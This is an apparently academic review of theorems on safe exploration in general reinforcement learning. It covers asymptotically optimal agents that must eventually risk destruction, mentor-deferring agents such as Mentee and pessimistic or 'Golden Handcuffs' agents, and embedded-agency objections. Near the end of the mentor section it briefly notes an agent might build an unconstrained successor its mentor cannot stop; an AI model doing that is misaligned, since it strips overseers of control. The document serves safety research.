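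A direct argument fills this gap in the proof for short tests. If the heaven at the end of a run, discounted to the start of the run, is worth more than the agent's usual value, the agent loses value every time the context occurs and it neglects the run. For an agent with a usual value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, this covers heavens that begin after at most 22 unrewarded steps. The proof does not establish that a weakly optimal agent would ever complete a longer sequence of deliberate steps that ends in its destruction.

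### How soon, and what counts as incapacitated

Neither theorem gives a timescale. Suppose the agent presses the switch with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, which is often enough to press it infinitely many times. If it makes ten decisions per second for a century, it presses the switch about 25 times, and the car has about a 78 per cent chance of surviving. An agent whose probability of pressing the switch fell faster could outlast any real machine's working life without contradicting the theorem.

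However, one switch is a very mild danger. If the world held a hundred such hazards and the agent tested each 25 times, it would have almost no chance of surviving the century. How soon a real agent would come to harm depends on how many dangers there are and how quickly it tries them, and the theorem specifies neither. Inq might take longer than the age of the universe to reach a danger ten steps away through exploration alone, because its chance of completing a given ten-step expedition is below one in $10^{30}$.

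Incapacitation, the alternative to destruction, also includes outcomes that are good for the agent. Imagine an agent that earns 0.5 per step in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a pit that destroys it, and the other leads to a room that it can never leave, where nothing can harm it and it earns 0.9 per step. By the lemma, the agent will eventually go through one of them. If it chooses the room, destruction becomes inaccessible and the agent counts as incapacitated, although it earns nearly twice as much as before. The theorem does not determine which door it will choose.

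Cohen and colleagues defend the word "incapacitated" in a footnote. They agree that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But they argue that "a person or an auto-pilot" would have to lose a huge amount of capacity to lose every means of self-destruction, and they mention that mental hospitals regard even pens as dangerous. This is convincing for a human body, which almost any useful tool can injure, but less so for software, because an agent with backups in many places might be very hard to destroy and still have all its abilities. The paper mentions copies only as a difficulty for defining destruction, since an agent that arranges for a copy to continue its work elsewhere may not really have been destroyed.

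Shah thought an agent's destruction was rather unlikely to become physically impossible, and therefore expected the agent to be destroyed. But the formal condition is easier to meet than physical impossibility, because destruction also becomes inaccessible if the risk per attempt shrinks towards zero, as it might if engineers improved the guard rails after every near miss.

### The same proof with a known list of states

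Cohen and colleagues call the danger fundamental rather than confined to finite-state MDPs, but they don't work through the finite-state case. Rerunning their proof for that case supports only part of the contrast.

Suppose the agent knows that its environment has exactly three visible states ("working", "wrecked" and one that it has never reached) and that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The copying environment then no longer belongs to the class, because it gives a reward on the 23rd press but not on the 22nd, although the car is in the same visible state both times. To do that, it would have to keep a count that the state doesn't record.

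In this class, the switch can only have fixed probabilities. Suppose each press has probability $p$ of taking the agent to the unknown state, where it would earn 1 per step forever. If the agent presses until this happens and earns nothing in the meantime, the value of doing so is

$$V = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} ,$$

ignoring wrecks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this exceeds the 0.8 from driving slowly only if $p$ is above about 4 per cent. After 340 presses without success, there is less than a one in a million chance that a switch with such a probability would have gone undetected. The agent can stop pressing and be almost certain that it has missed nothing worth having.

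Asymptotic optimality has to hold with probability 1. An agent that always stops after 340 presses has a tiny chance of missing a good switch forever. To meet the definition, it would have to keep pressing, and in the true environment it would eventually wreck the car. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds under the finite-state assumption, unless one accepts a small chance of error.

An agent that does its own testing will probably not survive, even if it accepts that chance. At the true risk of 1 per cent per press, the car has only about a 3 per cent chance of surviving 340 presses.

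Somebody else can then finish the testing. A manufacturer could try the switch on other cars, wrecking three or four on average in 340 presses, and then tell every later car not to press it. A wiring diagram, a manual, or a simulator whose builders knew what the switch did could settle the matter without any presses. The agent would also have a limited number of such questions. For example, a rover on a 40 by 40 grid with four possible moves has 6,400 state-action pairs to ask about.

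In the class of all computable environments, no number of tests can settle what an action will do next, whoever runs them. After a thousand useless presses of a button, an environment where the next press gives a reward fits everything observed so far exactly as well as the true environment does. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment can't rely on the button's manual either, because the manual is wrong in some of those environments.

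Cohen and colleagues nearly make this point when they discuss Kosoy's method for finite-state environments, in which an agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen its mentor take it there. They say they cannot use this method because their environments are not finite-state. Plaut and colleagues state the reason explicitly: with finitely many states and enough time, an agent can eventually ask about every one, but in the real world the exact same state never appears twice.

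### How far the list of tests stays finite

Other theorems measure the same difference by counting the steps at which an agent's value falls short of the optimal value by more than a chosen tolerance. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves an upper limit on this count for finite-state MDPs, without assuming that the environment is ergodic. If each action has at most two possible next states, the limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of state–action pairs.

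Environments without recurring states can have such a limit too. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) considers an agent that knows a list of $N$ arbitrary environments, which may depend on the whole history and one of which is the true one. Their algorithm, MERL, looks for the policy whose value differs most between the remaining environments. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward it receives with the predictions. It removes an environment from the list when the accumulated errors are too large. With high probability, the number of steps on which MERL is not near-optimal grows no faster than about $N \log^2 N$.

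The approach also works for some infinite classes, if a finite number of groups can cover the class and any given policy has nearly the same value in all environments within a group, after every history. Lattimore and colleagues show that the class of all computable environments has no uniform limit of this kind.

A harmless version of the switch, which pays nothing and never wrecks the car, shows why. Suppose an agent were guaranteed to fall short on no more than 1,000 steps in any environment. It would have to press the switch at least once every 1,000 steps or so, because the next press might lead to heaven and every step of delay would count as falling short. But if the switch is useless, each press also counts as falling short, because it loses a little value, and the 1,001st press breaks the guarantee. The same argument applies to any other limit.

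A limit on the number of bad steps does not guarantee safety, because it treats a trapped agent as optimal. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some unrealistic classes of environments, an agent minimises its bad steps by entering a trap immediately, since no later step then counts as bad. They call this a failure of the criterion.

These results imply that a world that is "not fully observable finite-state Markov", as Cohen and colleagues describe ours, can still leave the agent with a finite list of tests. For example, an environment with at most 1,000 hidden states can count only about 1,000 presses, so an agent that knows this limit can rule out a copy that pays out on the millionth press. Lattimore and colleagues cite finite limits for learning in such environments, although these limits grow exponentially.

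If the agent knows only that the number of hidden states is finite, the tests again never end, even though no environment in the class is infinitely complicated. Counting to $n$ takes finitely many states for any $n$, so the class again includes every copying environment in the switch example.

| What the agent knows about the environment | Presses needed before it can leave the switch alone | Chance that the car survives them |
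|---|---|---|
| Known visible states, fixed probabilities | About 340, to be almost certain | About 3% |
| At most 1,000 hidden states | About 1,000 or more | 0.004% or less |
| Some finite number of hidden states, or any computable environment | No number is enough | 0 |

For this car, the first two rows are already disastrous. In the last row the testing never ends, so people who did it on the agent's behalf could never finish. It never ends because there is no known limit on how much an environment can remember, which is also true of the real world. Whether the danger is fundamental therefore depends on whether a designer has to take seriously a switch that gives a reward only on its millionth press.

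### Refusing to seek the guarantee

A designer who doesn't take such switches seriously can choose not to seek asymptotic optimality, and the theorem then doesn't apply to the resulting agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend this themselves. They conclude that the field's familiar goals are unsuitable for safe exploration, and that researchers need to work out what they are trying to achieve instead. In his forum post, Cohen is blunter: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted entity explore for the agent.

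The theorem concerns a goal that researchers still pursue. In 2026, Kim and Lee presented AIQI's approximate version of the guarantee as an achievement.

In a comment on Cohen's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality, which means maximising expected reward under a prior, as AIXI does. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent makes a better trade-off between learning and staying safe than an asymptotically optimal one. But he saw no assurance that it would make the right trade-off, because that depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Another commenter looked for a guarantee weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be useful, perhaps by comparing the agent only with simple strategies, and didn't find a satisfactory one. Cohen's only suggestion was to require that the agent eventually do at least as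 well as a mentor.

Later work has tried several ways to do without the guarantee. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) has a universal prior and maximises expected value at almost all times, while mentors step in ever more rarely. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives the agent no mentor but lets it abstain from acting. But if every situation is equally far from anything the agent knows, it cannot safely find out where acting would be worthwhile, and it cannot keep its regret growing more slowly than time.

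Shah agreed that preventing every violation during learning would require a mentor who already knew how to avoid them, but he didn't accept that all exploration is unsafe. An agent with a good model of the world can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that exploring won't do permanent harm. Shah tries new foods he may not like because he is quite confident that they won't poison him, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to try the poisonous ones too.

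## The case for allowing irreversible mistakes but adding a mentor

Some researchers still allow for permanent mistakes in their model but drop the requirement that an agent learn everything by itself. When their agent is unsure, a mentor chooses the action. The mentor can be a person or a system that people already trust. The agent then only needs to approach its mentor's performance, rather than the best possible performance in every environment.

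### Why some help is necessary

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent must choose blindly between permanent good and permanent ruin. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent takes the left action with probability $p$. It loses an average of $p$ per step if Hell is on the left and $1-p$ if Hell is on the right. One of these numbers is at least one half, so no algorithm can make its loss per step vanish in both cases. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example with two states and two possible environments, so the difficulty does not come from the size of the class of environments.

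Plaut and colleagues list three ways around the problem of irreversible mistakes. Most theorists assume that every error is recoverable. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe. The third option is to give the agent outside help.

A mentor who knows the way to Heaven solves the problem by answering one question. An agent could trivially match its mentor by asking at every step, but it would never become independent. The theorems therefore have to show both that the agent does about as well as the mentor and that it asks on a shrinking share of steps.

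### Asking about a finite list of states

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment works and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, behaves in it. The advisor must be "$\epsilon$-sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$.

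The agent draws a hypothesis according to its current weights and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a while, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from the choice. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the action, as Cohen and colleagues' description of the method suggests, because it can also infer that the advisor might take it.

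As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, Kosoy's bound on the lost value shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of handovers grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the effective horizon 10,000 times as long, but the number of handovers rises only tenfold, and the bound on lost value falls tenfold.

The agent can eventually become much better than its advisor. If all the buttons on a machine are safe, someone who presses them at random is a sane advisor, and the agent still learns which button is best. This works because a sane advisor sooner or later demonstrates a good action in every state the agent asks about.

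In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the agent asks for a different kind of help. It specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when somebody runs it. In a large class of finite MDPs with traps, the algorithm keeps a form of regret over $T$ steps to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ while requesting only about $\log T$ steps of records. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that means a regret of 1,000 and 14 requested steps. But somebody has to run the fatal policies, so this kind of help suits an agent with an accurate simulator better than one with a human supervisor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) add in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the worst case both the regret and the number of requested steps grow in proportion to $T$, because they depend on how harmful an irreversible action can be.

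### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

If the same state never recurs, the agent must apply the mentor's answers to similar states. Plaut and colleagues (2024) first consider survival alone. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has an excellent average, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They therefore multiply the chances over all steps and require the agent's product to approach the mentor's.

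A perfectly safe mentor is provably not enough to keep an agent safe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section. An agent that asks the mentor 100 questions in a million steps learns about at most 100 sections and must guess in the others. It guesses wrong about half the time, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess, so its chance of surviving is about four in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

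The mentor's policy must therefore be simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that it comes from a known class of policies with finite VC dimension, provided that the situations are not too concentrated in one place. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of decisions. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than $x$ metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a far obstacle but not a nearer one.

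The agent also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $L$,

$$\left|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert s-s' \rVert .$$

Using the mentor's answer from a similar situation $s'$ is almost as safe as using the right answer for the current situation $s$. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

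The algorithm weights the candidate policies by how well they have predicted the mentor's answers, and uses them to propose an action. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action; otherwise it asks the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that such an agent can also earn high reward, a question their 2024 paper had left open. They compare an agent and a mentor who set out separately from the same start, so once the agent is in Hell, every later step that the mentor spends in Heaven adds to the agent's loss of reward. The proof relies on the algorithm's total expected harm over all $T$ steps shrinking towards zero as $T$ grows. The loss of reward is at most $T+1$ times a bound on that harm, so it grows more slowly than $T$.

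The number of questions may grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bounds on regret and on questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, an agent with $n=1$ asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, and one with $n=10$ asks about 530,000. With $n=10$, the share of steps with a question would fall to 1 per cent only after about $10^{44}$ steps. An earlier bound for infinite-state MDPs in which every error is recoverable has the same exponent, so the slow rate comes from the number of dimensions, not from the traps. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data could improve the rate considerably.

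### What similarity rules out

Local generalization excludes many of the environments that make the general setting difficult. Suppose a mentor has safely pressed an unlabelled switch 22 times and knows that the 23rd press would wreck the car. The class of all computable environments includes this case. But if the agent's description of its situation leaves out the number of presses, the 22nd and 23rd situations are identical, and under the assumption the mentor's earlier answer cannot become dangerous.

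The description could include the number of presses. A sufficiently large $L$ then permits the sudden change, but every new count is too far from earlier counts to be familiar, so the agent asks the mentor before every press. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound on the number of questions increases with the distance between the most different situations the agent meets. If the count can rise to $T$, the bound exceeds $T$ and so provides no useful limit.

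A better description may place the right situations close together. In the environment that rewards the agent for labelling timesteps "prime" or "composite", for example, it could put all the primes near one another. But to measure distances in that description, the agent would have to know which numbers are prime. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't need the description, only a way to find the distance to the nearest earlier situation. They acknowledge that they assume the agent can measure these distances perfectly, which is like assuming it has a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that nobody has such a detector.

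The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment's rules, but it does know which policies the mentor might have and which situations resemble each other. Describing it as having no prior knowledge is therefore only partly accurate. For a narrow task such as reading X-rays, designers may be able to supply both kinds of knowledge. An agent that may be given any task needs a measure of similarity that works for every task, and choosing that measure raises the same problem as choosing a prior.

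### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues built an agent for all computable environments, called Mentee, that needs no measure of similarity. It has a prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might have. Most of the time it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. To explore, it defers to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn:

$$p(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \geq 1}\;\sum_{0 \leq k < m} \frac{\min(1,\; \eta\, G_{m,k}/m)}{m^2(m+1)} .$$

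Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentorship, and $\eta$ is a constant. The inner sum leaves out any $k$ that reaches back before Mentee's first step. The rule resembles Inq's, except that the mentor chooses the exploratory actions and the information includes what Mentee learns about the mentor. If Mentee expects to gain 0.1 bits from one step of mentorship and $\eta = 1$, the term for $m=1$ adds 5 percentage points to the probability of deferring.

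Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee. The probability of deferring tends to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \geq 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1 .$$

The theorems assume that both priors have finite entropy, that the mentor's true policy is among the candidates, and that the effective horizon stays bounded. They don't require the mentor to be an expert. Under these assumptions, Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, so it eventually predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately. If Mentee expected more reward from that policy than from its own, it would switch.

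Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee starts from the agent's present position, so it still holds if Mentee has destroyed itself.

Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but it can still destroy itself while maximising reward. Suppose the mentor always drives slowly, for a reward of 0.8 per step, and never touches an unlabelled switch, so Mentee can't learn what the switch does by watching. If Mentee thinks there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that one press leads to a reward of 1 forever, and doesn't expect it to cause a wreck, pressing has the higher expected value. Mentee then presses the switch without asking, because it counts the press as exploiting what it knows, not as exploring. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could lead Mentee to its destruction.

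An experiment tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of $-30$ at every step forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps, while the other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

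However, the agents' prior made exploitation unusually safe. Before seeing a cell, they considered it equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A one in four chance of getting $-30$ forever makes entering an unknown cell very unattractive, so an agent that maximises expected reward has good reason to stay where the mentor has been. The experiment shows the benefit of safe exploration, but it hardly tests what happens when an agent underestimates a danger.

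### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make exploitation safe as well. Their agent ranks its models of the world by their current weight and keeps the most likely ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

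$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the set of models it has kept. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

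The safety proof reverses the construction behind the Try Everything lemma. For any event $E$, there is an environment $\mu_E$ that copies the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ first happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. No experience before $E$ can favor $\mu$ over $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among its models, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor. The same wide class of models that forces an asymptotically optimal agent to test everything therefore makes the pessimistic agent avoid anything unprecedented.

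With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)} ,$$

the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor has done so. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to it. Designers don't have to define $E$ or even recognise it. They only need to trust the mentor not to cause it, and a program must be able to detect it within the time and memory limits that define the class.

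The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-8}$. If $w(\mu)$ is instead $2^{-100}$, the limit is about $10^{-35}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, since the evidence from that period would increase the weight of the true environment.

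A very pessimistic agent can still act differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses "heads" or "tails" by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives one half. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads on more than half of all steps. Like Mentee, the agent is guaranteed to eventually do at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its probability of deferring tends to zero, but neither result includes a rate of convergence.

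Ebtekar and Cohen provide rates and a simpler agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The agent's universal prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, although true rewards are always between 0 and 1. An agent used to good rewards therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a great deal. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to bring its expected value below $-1$, at which point a mentor takes over.

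Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them. Under the schedule in the theorem, the agent at step $t$ hands control to one mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and follows it for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. For any fixed amount, the number of steps on which the agent falls short of its best mentor by more than that amount then grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over the first $T$ steps, again judged from the agent's own position. The mentors' share of the time in control shrinks slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 70 per cent around step one million and about 4 per cent around step one trillion.

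If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 bound, this doesn't depend on the complexity of the true environment. But each extra bit needed to describe a danger doubles the required $L$, and the bound on how often the agent hands control to the mentor for safety grows in proportion to $L$. For $L = 1{,}000$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment with a weight of $2^{-100}$, that bound is about 7 million steps.

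The agent also cannot tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty. Reaching step $2^{20}$ has a short description too, so with a large enough $L$ the agent would hand over to the mentor there for no useful reason. More seriously, Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent may be unable to achieve a good result that requires performance beyond any mentor's ability. Their agent is also incomputable. The 2020 paper restricts the class to make its agent computable, but the algorithm is still very slow.

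### How much the mentor has to know

| Method | Environments | What the mentor must be like | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finitely many states; finite list of hypotheses | Never takes a ruinous action, sometimes takes the best one | Near-optimal reward from the start |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finitely many states | Can run any policy the agent specifies | Low regret, unless irreversible actions are too harmful |
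| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Infinitely many visible states; exact distances | Has a policy simple enough to learn | Close to the mentor's reward from the same start |
| Mentee | All computable environments | Has a policy among the agent's candidates | At least the mentor's reward from the agent's position; only exploration is safe |
| Cohen and Hutter | All environments within chosen limits on time and memory | Has a policy among the agent's candidates; avoids catastrophe | As for Mentee, and probably never the first to cause a given event |
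| Golden Handcuffs | All computable environments | All mentors avoid catastrophe | Close to the best mentor from the agent's position; never the first to cause a simple event |

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre advisor, but in the general setting, any guarantee Cohen and colleagues knew of that was stronger than matching the mentor also led the agent to destruction or incapacitation. A guarantee of matching the mentor is only as good as the mentor, since an agent that follows its mentor off a cliff has no regret relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues wrote in 2024 that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI.

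A human mentor can help protect an agent even from dangers that nobody has ever met, because a mentor who acts needs to know less than a supervisor who approves or blocks the agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they wouldn't recognise it as dangerous when they saw it. A pessimistic agent avoids that sequence too, because it has no precedent. The mentor's ignorance is therefore not a serious weakness for dangers that only the agent's own inventiveness would create.

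The mentor has a harder task when the world changes by itself, for instance when a new disease appears or a competitor releases a new kind of machine. The agent may hand over control because the situation is new, but it is new to the mentor as well. A cautious person may still know a safe response, such as stopping the machine, but during surgery or a flight, stopping may be as dangerous as continuing.

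The agent can also lead its mentor into unfamiliar situations. In the coin example, let $E$ be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices favour heads. A mentor who made every choice would probably never cause $E$. Cohen and Hutter prove that with the pessimistic agent in charge, $E$ happens with probability 1, but their safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause $E$ first. So the mentor must usually cause it, by choosing heads after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to certainty. Anyone who trusts a mentor "not to cause a catastrophe" must therefore trust what the mentor would do after a long history that the agent has shaped. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise that mentors inherit the results of other policies' actions, and leave open how feasible it is to keep mentors safe in those conditions.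 They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something more like parenting. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time the child leaves, it should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Plaut and colleagues similarly want agents to learn from bad experiences that aren't catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning, though their 2025 model doesn't include this. A mentor of this kind wouldn't have to foresee every situation, but the agent would have to infer from the broken arm that a broken neck is worse, and Mentee has no guarantee of making such inferences correctly.

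## The case that this class of environments misdescribes real AI systems

Most guarantees for agents with mentors, like those for agents that explore alone, depend on the true environment being one of the candidates the agent started with. Critics of the general setting argue that this assumption fails once the world contains other agents of the same kind, even if the candidates include every computable environment. They also object that real systems have limited computation, and that developers use rewards for a different purpose than the theory assumes.

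### An agent inside the world it models

These theorems all assume an agent that sits outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what changes when the agent is part of its environment, as a robot's computer is part of the room the robot moves around in. Such an agent's models of the world have to fit inside the world they describe, and accidents, other agents or its own actions can alter the physical parts it is made of. In the theory of AIXI, nothing that happens in the environment can damage the calculation that picks AIXI's next action.

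Theorems about Bayesian learning usually require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's candidate environments include the true one. An agent whose models must fit inside the world can fail this requirement when the world contains another agent like it. Suppose each agent's candidates are all programs that are up to 20 bits long and need at most 1,000 computing steps per prediction. There are about 2 million of them, so an agent that runs them all needs up to 2 billion steps for one prediction. A program that simulates the world has to simulate the other agent too. Unless there is some shortcut, this takes far more than 1,000 steps, so the program is not among the candidates. Including slower programs doesn't help, because it makes both agents slower too.

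Admitting all computable environments removes the limit on computing steps, but it still excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. Such a world isn't computable because AIXI itself is incomputable, since no program can calculate its mixture of all these environments. Genewein and colleagues list among the theory's shortcomings that AIXI can't consider itself part of its environment or consider that it may be dealing with another AIXI.

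One version of this objection can be answered if physics is computable, because every machine in the universe is then computable too, and the class of all computable environments contains the real world however many intelligent machines there are. But a computable universe can't contain AIXI, which is incomputable. The theory can therefore describe one ideal agent among computable things, but not several ideal agents together, and competition or negotiation between equally capable machines is one of the main things a theory of advanced AI should cover.

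Supporters of the theory accept much of this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) formalizes common complaints about AIXI as an embedded agent and proves that the failures occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts both its own actions and its observations.

The main repair uses reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices on which Kim and Lee's AIQI also relies. Such an oracle answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs "heads" with a probability above some threshold. A program could ask this about itself, with a threshold of one half, and then do the opposite of the answer, which would make any fixed answer wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs "heads" with probability exactly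 one half, so the random answer is allowed.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers every environment that a program with such an oracle can compute. Programs with the oracle can also compute the Bayes-optimal agents for this class, so the class includes worlds containing those agents. This restores the grain of truth, but it doesn't ensure that the agents learn to play well against one another. In one of the paper's examples, a Bayesian agent in an unknown environment ends up playing suboptimally. If all the agents use a method such as Thompson sampling, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to any computable game, including games the players don't know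 in advance.

This repair has a drawback for safety, because a Thompson sampler finds out whether a wreck is permanent by wrecking the car. Cohen and colleagues' proof that an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything also seems to carry over to the larger class. The proof requires only that the class contain the true environment and copies of it that reward a behaviour from the $n$th try onward. A program with the oracle can simulate these copies if it can simulate the original.

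*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, but its agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each candidate it considers is a whole "universe" that gives probabilities for both, so the agent's choices can be evidence about the rest of the world. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Suppose each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and its partner nothing. An agent defects if it treats its copy's choice as independent of its own, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. If it expects the copy to make the same choice, it compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates if it thinks the chance of a matching choice is above about 71 per cent.

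Such correlations are common among AI systems, because developers run many copies of the same model. They also affect the risk from traps. Suppose 100 copies of a driver each have an unlabelled switch and reason alike about it, and each press has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrecking that copy's car. If one copy presses its switch once, they all do, and the chance of losing at least one car is 63 per cent. An analysis that treats each driver separately gives only the 1 per cent risk to each car.

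The ideal version of this agent still requires an oracle that nobody can build. Programs can approximate the oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls its solution purely theoretical.

### A world too large to learn

No program can reproduce AIXI's choices exactly, even with unlimited time and memory. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent is useless for guiding practical research unless it is at least limit computable, meaning that approximations eventually settle on the right answer. They then prove that AIXI is not limit computable.

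One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would do, but it may be impossible to determine whether they are tied or differ very slightly. The other reason is that the usual definition of value assumes the interaction never ends. Leike and Hutter show that an agent is limit computable if it accepts any action within a small tolerance of the best and uses a different definition of value.

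Incomputability is also a problem in narrower settings. Leike and Hutter note that planning is undecidable in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), so no program can solve every case, even though a POMDP may have only a few hidden states. Efficient planning algorithms exist for finite-state Markov decision processes (MDPs).

A more direct problem for the safety argument is that every real agent is computable, and no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Strictly speaking, then, Cohen and colleagues' main theorem does not apply to any machine that anyone could build.

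But the danger doesn't depend on unlimited computation. It arises even in a small class containing only the toy car with the unlabelled switch and, for every $n$, a copy in which the reward is 1 forever from the $n$th press of the switch. An agent that presses the switch with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and otherwise drives slowly, is strongly optimal in this class. A few lines of code can implement it, given a source of random numbers. If the switch never leads to the reward, the agent keeps pressing it until it wrecks the car.

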